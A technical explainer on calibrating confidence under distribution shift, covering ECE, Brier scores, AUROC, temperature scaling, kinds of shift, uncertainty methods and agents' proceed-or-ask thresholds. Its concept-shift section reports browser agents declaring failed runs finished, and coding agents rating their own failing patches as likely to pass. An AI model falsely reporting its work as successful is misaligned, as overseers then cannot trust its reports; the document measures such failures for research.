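# Confidence calibration under distribution shift, and what it implies for AI agents

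## Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

In machine learning, confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its answer being right or its task succeeding. An image classifier that labels a photograph "cat" with probability 0.92 has a confidence of 0.92. Calibration is the agreement between a system's confidence and its success rate. When a calibrated system gives 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. A system is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its success rate, and underconfident if it is lower. The concept comes from the forecasting literature. According to *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026), machine learning researchers returned to it after a 2017 paper found that deep neural networks were systematically overconfident.

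A system that is calibrated on one population of cases may not be calibrated on another. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to fit a system and the data it receives in use. Shift can lower a system's accuracy without changing its confidence. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by acting on websites, tools or software. Shift is a practical problem for them because these environments change often and an agent acts on its mistakes.

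Write $c$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, with $Y=1$ for success and $Y=0$ for failure. A system is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that it gives. The condition applies to groups of predictions. One prediction of 80% that fails is no evidence of anything much.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of successes in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

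$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Take ten invented predictions:

| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
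| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.256 |

The Brier score is the mean of the last column, 0.256. The ECE calculation treats each confidence level as a bin. Three of the four predictions at 0.9 succeed, a gap of 0.15. Two of the four at 0.6 succeed, a gap of 0.10. One of the two at 0.2 succeeds, a gap of 0.30 in the other direction. The ECE is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.16.

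Discrimination is the system's ability to tell a coming success from a coming failure, which neither number measures directly. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table has six successes and four failures, which make 24 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and the two tie in 8, so the AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24, or 0.625.

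Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration, or the reverse. Suppose a second system assigns a confidence of 0.98 to each of the six successes and 0.92 to each of the four failures. Its AUROC is a perfect 1. With bins a tenth wide, however, all ten predictions fall into the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.956 and the success rate is 0.60, so the ECE is about 0.36. A third system assigns every case 0.60, the base rate (the overall share of successes). Its ECE is zero here and would stay near zero on fresh data with the same base rate, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it ranks no case above another. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, explain that such uninformative predictions can achieve a low ECE because ECE is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster gives its true probabilities.

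The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. It equals reliability (the squared calibration gaps) minus resolution (how far the groups' success rates spread around the base rate) plus a term that depends only on the base rate. For the ten predictions, this is 0.031 − 0.015 + 0.240 = 0.256. The constant forecaster scores slightly better, at 0.240, because the first system's calibration gaps add more to its score than its sorting of the cases subtracts.

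Measurements on real agents show the same pattern. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate whether patches written by a coding agent built on the same model would pass their tests. They used 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard software repairs. GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished patches a 73% chance of passing on average, but only 35% passed. Its ECE was 0.42 and its AUROC 0.58. Post-hoc calibration with Platt scaling, a correction fitted afterwards on labelled outcomes, reduced the ECE to 0.01. Platt scaling passes every estimate through the same smooth, increasing curve, so the ranking of the patches didn't change and the estimates remained nearly useless for choosing between them. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) likewise obtained an ECE of 0.031 but an AUROC of only 0.644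 for agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent's confidence estimates are useful.

ECE also depends on choices unrelated to the system, such as how predictions are binned. Putting the table's 0.6 and 0.2 predictions into one bin halves the ECE to 0.08, because one group's overconfidence cancels much of the other's underconfidence. Putting all the predictions into a single bin lowers it to 0.04.

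Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. If a system is perfectly calibrated at 0.8 and a bin holds ten of its predictions, the observed success rate will miss 0.8 by about 0.10 on average by chance, and ECE counts every such miss as error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times with 200 predictions and 15 bins of equal width, and the binned estimate was systematically too high. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and bins holding equal numbers of predictions had less bias than bins of equal width. Selecting a correction method by standard ECE gave the same choice as a more careful reference estimate for three of ten image models, while selecting by a less biased estimator did so for seven. *V-ECE* replaces bins with a fitted recalibration function and tests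 it on held-out data, which gives an estimate that on average cannot exceed the true error. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a squared-error version of ECE, the bias of the binned estimate fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of observations. Agent studies often have only a hundred or so tasks, because each run is expensive, so small differences in ECE between methods deserve little weight.

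### Agents and where their confidence comes from

An agent works in a loop. The language model chooses an action, such as a click, a command or a tool call, and the environment returns an observation. The environment consists of the websites, tools or software, together with the feedback they return. Each action and observation is added to the history from which the model chooses its next action. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write the full record, or trajectory, as $\tau=(s_0,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_T,o_T)$, a starting state followed by actions and observations in turn. The outcome $Y$ belongs to the whole task, so the useful confidence after step $t$ is the probability that the run will eventually succeed given its history $h_t$, as Hathidara (2026) defines it in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, and not the probability that the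 latest step was correct.

Such a number can come from token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and these can be averaged over the last step or the whole run. They take almost no extra work to collect where the provider exposes them. But they measure how predictable the text was, and a fluent plan can still fail.

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model outputs when prompted. Hathidara's agent outputs a whole number from 0 to 100 with each action. Without further training, the numbers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, were close to useless, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58 across three simulated environments. Kaddour and colleagues collected confidence estimates before, during and after the work. They found that seeing the finished patch tended to make discrimination slightly worse, although the differences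 were within the noise.

A third source of confidence estimates is an internal probe, a small classifier that predicts success from the model's hidden activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network) instead of from what the model writes. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on a single activation vector, recorded before the model had written any code, predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains similar linear probes at each layer and at several positions just after the instruction. Such a probe receives the same vector on every attempt at the same prompt, so it can learn which tasks are hard but cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

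Finally, success predictors are separate models that read a full or partial trajectory and estimate the probability that the run succeeds. Zhang and colleagues' method, for example, condenses a run's token probabilities into 48 summary features and feeds them to a logistic regression. Published predictors often reach AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, but Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show that a predictor can score this high without being able to tell which runs of a given task will succeed. One agent attempted two repair tasks from the Django web framework ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignores the trajectory and assigns every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs and 0.50 within either task. It is also perfectly calibrated.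 It would help someone decide which task to attempt, but not whether to stop a run already under way.

Calibrated confidence matters because an agent compares its confidence with a threshold to decide whether to proceed, stop or ask a person. Suppose an unnoticed failure causes a loss $L$, and asking a person, who then prevents the failure, causes a loss $A$. Proceeding at success probability $p$ has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$, so the agent should proceed when $p > 1-A/L$. If $L$ is ten times $A$, the threshold is 0.9. If the agent is overconfident and runs with a confidence of 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, the expected loss from proceeding on those runs is four times the loss from asking. In experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, 72% of the estimates that ordinary review gave to failing patches were 0.7 or higher, so a rule that accepted every patch rated 0.7 or above would have accepted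 most of the failures.

With enough labelled runs, a developer could choose the threshold by trial and error, without interpreting the scores as probabilities. A new environment has no labelled runs yet, so the developer has to reuse the old threshold. Even when the probabilities are calibrated, two runs with the same risk can call for different treatment. Lin and colleagues point out that sending an email to the wrong person is harder to undo than opening the wrong file.

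### Kinds of shift

Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the outcome, which for a classifier is the correct label. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the right action and whether it works. Kinds of distribution shift differ in which part of the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ changes.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Ovadia and colleagues blurred and otherwise distorted test photographs, which left the correct labels unchanged. For agents, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, reworded users' requests and renamed tools without altering what the tools did. Calibration can fail under covariate shift even though $p(y \mid x)$ is unchanged. A system might report 0.8 confidence on equal numbers of easy inputs, which it gets right 95% of the time, and hard inputs, which it gets right 65% of the time. If hard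 inputs come to make up four fifths of that group, the system's accuracy at 0.8 confidence falls from 80% to 71%.

A change of base rate, also known as label shift, alters $p(y)$ while the inputs typical of each outcome, $p(x \mid y)$, stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease and still used during an outbreak. The disease causes the same symptoms, but a patient with a cough is now more likely to have it. With a base rate of 50%, a confidence of 0.8 means that the evidence favours success by four to one. At a base rate of 20%, the prior odds are one to four, so the same evidence gives a probability of 50%. AUROC does not change, because it depends only on how successes rank against failures. Pure label shift is hard to find among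 agents. The recorded runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed include one collection in which 17% succeed and another in which 48% do. A predictor fitted on the first would start from far too low a base rate on the second, but the two collections also differ in their models and the software around them.

The relation $p(y \mid x)$ can also change, which is called concept shift. For classifiers, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of two classes that merge into one when the labelling changes. For an agent, concept shift occurs when a familiar signal stops meaning what it used to. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered websites in several ways, one of which made a page show "Saved" when the server had saved nothing. Across all the alterations, between 54% and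 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had in fact failed, depending on the agent. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) silently switched which group of tools was reliable in the middle of a session, and by then some models had settled into a fixed routine. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation it has learned. Unlike a classifier, however, an agent can check whether a signal still holds, for example by reloading the page to see whether the data was saved.

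In domain shift, the inputs come from a different source, and several kinds of shift may occur together. A hospital that replaces its scanner may alter the images, the patients it refers for scanning and the habits of the doctors who label the results. Lv and colleagues moved an agent from looking up addresses to registering medical patients, keeping only the underlying sequence of searching, selecting and confirming. *TimeWarp* (2026) sets the same web tasks on successive versions of a site, with different layouts, content and functions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) similarly changes the environments of command-line agents. It found that every model did worse in the changed environments, and that a high score in the original ones did not reliably predict which models would adapt. Most real deployments combine several kinds of shift, so when calibration fails, it is hard to identify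 the cause and choose the right correction.

Some inputs belong to no class the model knows. Ovadia and colleagues showed pictures of house numbers to a classifier of animals and vehicles. No answer is right, so confidence can't be compared with accuracy, and one can only check whether it drops. For an agent, the equivalent is an impossible task. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) creates such tasks by removing the tools that every successful run had used. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago scrolled endlessly. The agent's confidence is easier to judge than the classifier's because an impossible task still has an outcome, which is failure. The calibrated confidence is therefore zero, unless the scoring rewards a refusal.

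## Temperature scaling, and why a correction fitted on old data can fail on new data

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2017 paper by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, drew machine learning researchers back to calibration. In 2005, other researchers had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class problems. The 2017 paper compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much too high, with an ECE of 0.165.

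The ECE grew as the networks became deeper and wider. A likely reason is the training loss, the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower this loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images rose. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause. They found that temperature scaling, a correction with a single fitted number, removed most of the overconfidence on test data like the training data.

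### The temperature scaling algorithm

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each of its $K$ classes. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number $T$ before this step:

$$q_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

The confidence is the largest of the $q_k$. Setting $T=1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes, and a lower one concentrates it on the top class.

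To choose $T$, a developer freezes the network, runs it on labelled examples held out from training, and picks the value that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood. Suppose a classifier gives the logits 4, 2 and 1 to "cat", "dog" and "fox" for each of 100 held-out photographs, of which 63 show cats, 23 dogs and 14 foxes.

| $T$ | Cat | Dog | Fox | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
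| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The original network is 84% confident in "cat" and right 63% of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 63%, which matches its accuracy. In a real held-out set, the logits differ from photograph to photograph, so the fitted $T$ is a compromise among them.

Fitting the temperature takes a fraction of a second. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a unique minimum if the held-out set contains at least one error. Without any errors, the best temperature is zero, which makes the classifier certain of every prediction. This is a danger with small held-out sets, and one safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

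Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet from 0.165 to 0.013. It cut the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 0.055 to 0.019. It lowered the ECE for 18 of the 19 combinations of network and dataset that Guo and colleagues tried, and the exception was a classifier of Reuters news articles that was already well calibrated. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 0.255 because it had about 10,000 parameters to fit on 5,000 images.

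Temperature scaling is probably still the most widely used correction for classifiers with many classes, but it is no longer the best. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared correction methods on 624 multiclass combinations of model and dataset. Structured matrix scaling, a version of matrix scaling with penalties that prevent overfitting, performed best overall. The test data came from the same distribution as the data used to fit the corrections, so these results don't show which method works best under shift.

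Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which keeps the logits in the same order, so the chosen answer and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear transformation of the logits preserves the chosen answer in general. When there are more than two classes, however, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. For example, one photograph might have a single serious rival class, with a logit 2 below the top one, while another has nine rivals, each 4.5 below. Their confidences are 0.88 and 0.91 at $T=1$, but 0.73 and 0.51 at $T=2$. Temperature scaling can therefore alter AUROC a little, unlike Platt scaling of a single confidence score.

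### How covariate shift breaks calibration

Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, validation and test data all came from the same distribution. When that assumption fails, temperature scaling may not reduce calibration error. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear satellite images changed the ECE on cloudy ones from 0.400 to 0.403. Clouds may change more than the mix of inputs, but calibration can fail even when only that mix changes, which is called pure covariate shift.

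Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability that the system succeeds on input $x$, and let $s(x)$ be the system's score, which is its confidence after any correction. Let $w(x)=p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$ be the density ratio, which is 2 for an input that is twice as common in the new data as in the old. Under pure covariate shift, $\eta(x)$ stays the same because neither the system nor the relation between inputs and correct labels has changed. All averages below are over the old data.

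If the system is calibrated on the old data, then among the cases with score $s$ the average of $\eta$ is $s$:

$$E[\eta \mid s]=s$$

In the new data, each kind of case counts $w$ times as much as before. The accuracy at score $s$ becomes a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)=\frac{E[w\,\eta \mid s]}{E[w \mid s]}$$

Subtracting $s$, which equals $E[\eta \mid s]$, and putting everything over the same denominator gives the calibration gap:

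$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)-s=\frac{E[w\,\eta \mid s]-E[w \mid s]\,E[\eta \mid s]}{E[w \mid s]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\eta \mid s)}{E[w \mid s]}$$

If the harder cases among those with the same score have become more common, the covariance is negative and the system is overconfident at that score. If the easier ones have become more common, the system is underconfident.

In the earlier example, the cases with a score of 0.80 went from half easy (95% right) and half hard (65% right) to one fifth easy and four fifths hard. Call the easy cases familiar and the hard ones unfamiliar. If the total share of cases scored 0.80 stays the same, $w$ is 0.4 for the familiar cases and 1.6 for the unfamiliar ones, with an average of 1. The covariance is

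$$0.5\,(0.4-1)(0.95-0.80)+0.5\,(1.6-1)(0.65-0.80)=-0.09$$

Accuracy is therefore 0.80 − 0.09 = 0.71, while the score is still 0.80. If the new data also contained twice as many cases with this score, both the covariance and the average of $w$ would double, so the gap would stay at 0.09.

A gap of this size can reverse a decision. With a threshold of 0.75, an agent would proceed on a score of 0.80 even though the true success rate of 71% is too low.

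Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, give a simulated case where the error goes the other way. They trained a small network to separate two classes and used the old data to correct its probabilities. Among the old points that it then scored between 0.7 and 0.8, between 70% and 80% were positive, as calibration requires. Among the new points in the same range, nearly all were positive, so the scores were too low. The correction left the network less well calibrated on the new data than it had been without the correction.

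### Differences hidden behind one score

The size of the gap depends on how much $\eta$ varies among cases with the same score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap can't exceed the standard deviation of $\eta$ at that score times the ratio of $w$'s standard deviation to its mean. In the example, these two factors are 0.15 and 0.6, and their product, 0.09, equals the 9-point gap.

Ordinary calibration measurements don't detect this variation. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk model that assigns a group of people a probability of 0.6. Everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, while only 20% of the other half did. For squared error, the grouping loss is the average variance of $\eta$ among cases with the same score. Nobody can observe $\eta$ for a single case, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues obtain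 a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing cases with similar scores into regions and comparing the regions' success rates. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language models, notably under distribution shift.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme possibility. A language model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and the 20% of answers that are wrong all confuse minutes with hours, so its ECE is zero. If users then asked only questions that cause this confusion, the model would get every answer wrong with a confidence of 0.8.

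A forecaster that gives every case the base rate is the most exposed to a change in the overall success rate, because its calibration error equals the full change. The coding agent that Kaddour and colleagues studied comes close to this. It ranked patches little better than chance, so after Platt scaling most of its estimates must have been near the 35% base rate. On a new mix of tasks where 20% of patches passed, those estimates could be up to about 15 points too high.

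### When calibration survives

Calibration survives covariate shift if the score already equals $\eta(x)$ for every input. Cases with the same score then have the same chance of success, so changing their mix cannot affect calibration. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves this for medical prediction models, provided the new patients all resemble some of the old ones. If the new data contains inputs that never occurred in the old data, $w$ is undefined for those inputs, and calibration on the old data guarantees nothing about them.

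Van Amsterdam's more general claim, that models predicting an outcome from its causes stay calibrated when the mix of patients changes, depends on a stricter kind of calibration than the paper defines. The formal definition requires the success rate to be right only on average at each score, as in the 80% example, but the proof requires it to be right for every input. Few models can meet this stricter standard, which medical statisticians call strong calibration. According to Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, it "occurs only in utopia".

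Calibration also holds if the change in mix is unrelated to $\eta$ among cases with the same score, because the covariance is then zero. Suppose more of the inputs now come from mobile phones, but phones are equally common among the familiar and unfamiliar cases at each score. The share of unfamiliar cases stays at one half, so accuracy stays at 80%. Calibration also holds if the only change is that low scores become more frequent. Overall accuracy then falls, but average confidence falls with it, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show that calibration has failed.

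This condition is hard to check in advance. A developer can estimate $w$ from unlabelled inputs, but needs observed outcomes to learn how $\eta$ varies.

### Why one temperature cannot repair the gap

A developer with labels from the new data could fit a new temperature. In a two-class problem, $T=1.55$ lowers a confidence of 0.80 to 0.71, which matches the average accuracy on the new mix. But familiar and unfamiliar cases with the same logits still get the same confidence, which is now 24 points too low for the familiar cases and 6 points too high for the unfamiliar ones. If the old mix returned, the system would be underconfident by 9 points on average.

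Dey and colleagues divide the expected squared error into randomness in the outcome, differences between cases that receive the same score, and errors in the score's average level. Adjusting the score can remove only the last of these. For the new mix, the Brier score at a confidence of 0.80 is 0.214. Lowering the confidence to 0.71 removes 0.008 of this. Another 0.014 comes from the difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases, which the score hides, and the remaining 0.192 is randomness that no predictor could remove.

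The new temperature also changes scores that were already calibrated. Suppose an equal number of cases have a score of 0.95, all of them are familiar, and the system still gets 95% of them right.

| Original score | Accuracy on new data | Confidence at $T=1.55$ | Confidence at $T=1.18$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 71% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The temperature that corrects the lower score makes the higher one 8 points too low. Fitting one temperature to both gives $T=1.18$, which is wrong for each. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, point out that a temperature above 1 lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and they instead train a small network to choose a temperature for each input. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, also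 fitted one temperature to a mixed collection, made up of photographs distorted in 75 different ways and the undistorted originals. Confidence was well calibrated across the whole collection but much less so for single kinds of distortion.

A single temperature is enough when the shift affects all cases alike. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, analyses a simple classifier for networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another. The classifier's confidence is $\sigma(t)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $t$ is the size of the logit. After the shift, its accuracy is $\sigma(\kappa t)$, with the same $\kappa$ for every case. If $\kappa=0.5$, predictions made with a confidence of 0.88 are right 73% of the time, and a temperature of $1/\kappa=2$ corrects this and every other score exactly. Fitting on the old data would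 give a temperature of 1 instead, because $\kappa$ was 1 there. On five real datasets, one temperature chosen using labels from the new data restored calibration, but Bahi's method for estimating it without labels was unreliable.

When the gap between confidence and accuracy differs between groups of inputs, the correction needs information about the inputs as well as the confidence score. Pampari and Ermon reweight the old examples to match the new mix of inputs before fitting the correction. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) builds on proofs that a predictor calibrated within a rich enough set of groups stays calibrated under covariate shift.

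## The 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods under shift

Temperature scaling cannot distinguish inputs with the same logits. Other methods run several versions of a network on each input, and their disagreement gives extra information about that input. Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods of both kinds on images, text and advertising data that they made less and less like the training data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse under every method. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, were the most robust overall. Ovadia and colleagues also published their models' predictions, which other researchers have since reanalysed.

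### How the methods work

Plain softmax, the baseline, is the uncorrected confidence of one ordinary network. Temperature scaling corrects it with a temperature fitted on the original distribution.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at every step, so that the network does not depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off when the network makes predictions, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. It runs the same input through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and averages the resulting probabilities. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 passes per photograph, although additional passes helped less after about five. The method needs only one training run, but the repeated passes add computation to every prediction.

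A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks with the same design. Each one trains on the whole training set, starting from different random weights. The ensemble's probability for class $k$ is the average of the members' probabilities:

$$\bar q_k(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}q_k^{(m)}(x)$$

The 2019 ensembles had ten members, so training, storage and prediction all cost about ten times as much as for a single network.

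Stochastic variational inference (SVI) treats the network's weights as uncertain. Each weight has a normal distribution instead of a single value, and training adjusts the mean and spread. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, set out the procedure. For each batch of training examples, the algorithm draws random weights from the current distributions, computes predictions with them, and changes the means and spreads to lower this loss:

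$$-E_{w\sim r}\bigl[\log p(y\mid x,w)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here $r$ is the learned distribution over all the weights $w$, and $\pi$ is a prior distribution over them. The first term falls as the predictions fit the labels better. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $r$ has moved from the prior. Weights that hardly affect the fit can therefore keep a wide spread. SVI predicts by drawing many sets of weights from $r$ and averaging their predictions, as Monte Carlo dropout does with its thinned networks.

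The two last-layer variants apply dropout or SVI only at the final layer. The rest of the network runs once per input, so these variants need little extra compute.

### The shifted data

| Data | Network | Shift | Wholly foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet | Rotation by up to 180 degrees; sideways translation | Letters of the alphabet |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in 10 classes | 20-layer ResNet | 16 types of corruption at 5 strengths | House numbers |
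| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 50-layer ResNet | The same corruptions | None |
| 20 Newsgroups, online messages | LSTM, a recurrent network | Messages from the 10 newsgroups left out of training | Sentences from a general text collection |
| Criteo, 37 million records of online advertisements | Network with three hidden layers | Random replacement of category values | None |

The corruptions include noise, blur and weather effects. Rotating digits is a less pure case of covariate shift, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6. Messages from the left-out newsgroups are in effect foreign inputs too, because they fit none of the classifier's ten classes.

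### Results on corrupted photographs

Each photograph test set has 80 corrupted versions (16 corruptions at five strengths each). The table gives the quartiles of ECE across these versions. An upper quartile of 0.288, for example, means that a quarter of the versions had an ECE of 0.288 or more.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
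|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
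| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted images, cutting the median ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.127 to 0.049, but its advantage shrank as the corruption grew. Ensembles had their largest lead at the upper quartile, where their ECE on ImageNet was 0.053, against 0.129 for temperature scaling. At the lower quartile, dropout had a smaller ECE than ensembles on both datasets. A developer who compared the methods only on mildly corrupted images could therefore have picked dropout and ended up with worse calibration under stronger shift.

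Ensembles were also the most accurate method under corruption and had the best Brier scores. Their median Brier score on ImageNet was 0.667, compared with 0.726 for temperature scaling and 0.733 for plain softmax. (These scores sum the squared errors over all classes, so they can be as high as 2.) Dropout's confidence matched its accuracy better than plain softmax's did, with a median ECE less than half as large, but its predictions were less informative overall, and its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754.

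Calibration got steadily worse as the corruptions grew stronger. Krishnan and Tickoo used the published predictions to calculate plain softmax's average ECE on CIFAR-10 at each strength, starting from 0.046 on clean images. Two later experiments also tracked calibration as corruption grew stronger, using other networks. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports results for temperature scaling with a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, tested deep ensembles of four 50-layer ResNets on CIFAR-100. The rows below come from different networks and datasets, so only the trend within each row is meaningful.

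| Corruption strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax, CIFAR-10: ECE | 0.098 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.236 | 0.315 |
| Temperature scaling, ImageNet: ECE | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of four, CIFAR-100: ECE | 0.064 | 0.091 | 0.123 | 0.164 | 0.221 |
| Ensemble of four, CIFAR-100: accuracy | 68.5% | 60.4% | 53.4% | 46.0% | 35.7% |

Ensembles reduce miscalibration under shift but don't remove it. Between the weakest and the strongest corruption, the accuracy of the CIFAR-100 ensembles fell by 33 points and their ECE rose by 16 points. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, their average confidence fell by about 17 points, roughly half as much as it should have.

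### Variational inference on small and large datasets

The methods ranked differently on MNIST. SVI had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but by far the best Brier score on heavily rotated or translated ones. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on the ordinary digits, but under shift it did worse than every other method except plain softmax.

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, reanalysed the same predictions. For each image, they added classes from most to least probable until the total reached 95%, then checked whether the resulting set contained the correct label. On rotated digits, SVI's sets contained it 71% of the time, the ensembles' sets 52% and plain softmax's 47%. But SVI's sets were also larger, averaging 4.9 of the ten digits against 2.1 for the ensembles. Even on ordinary digits,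 they averaged 1.5 against 1.04. Some of SVI's lead on MNIST therefore came from being less confident on all digits, rotated or not.

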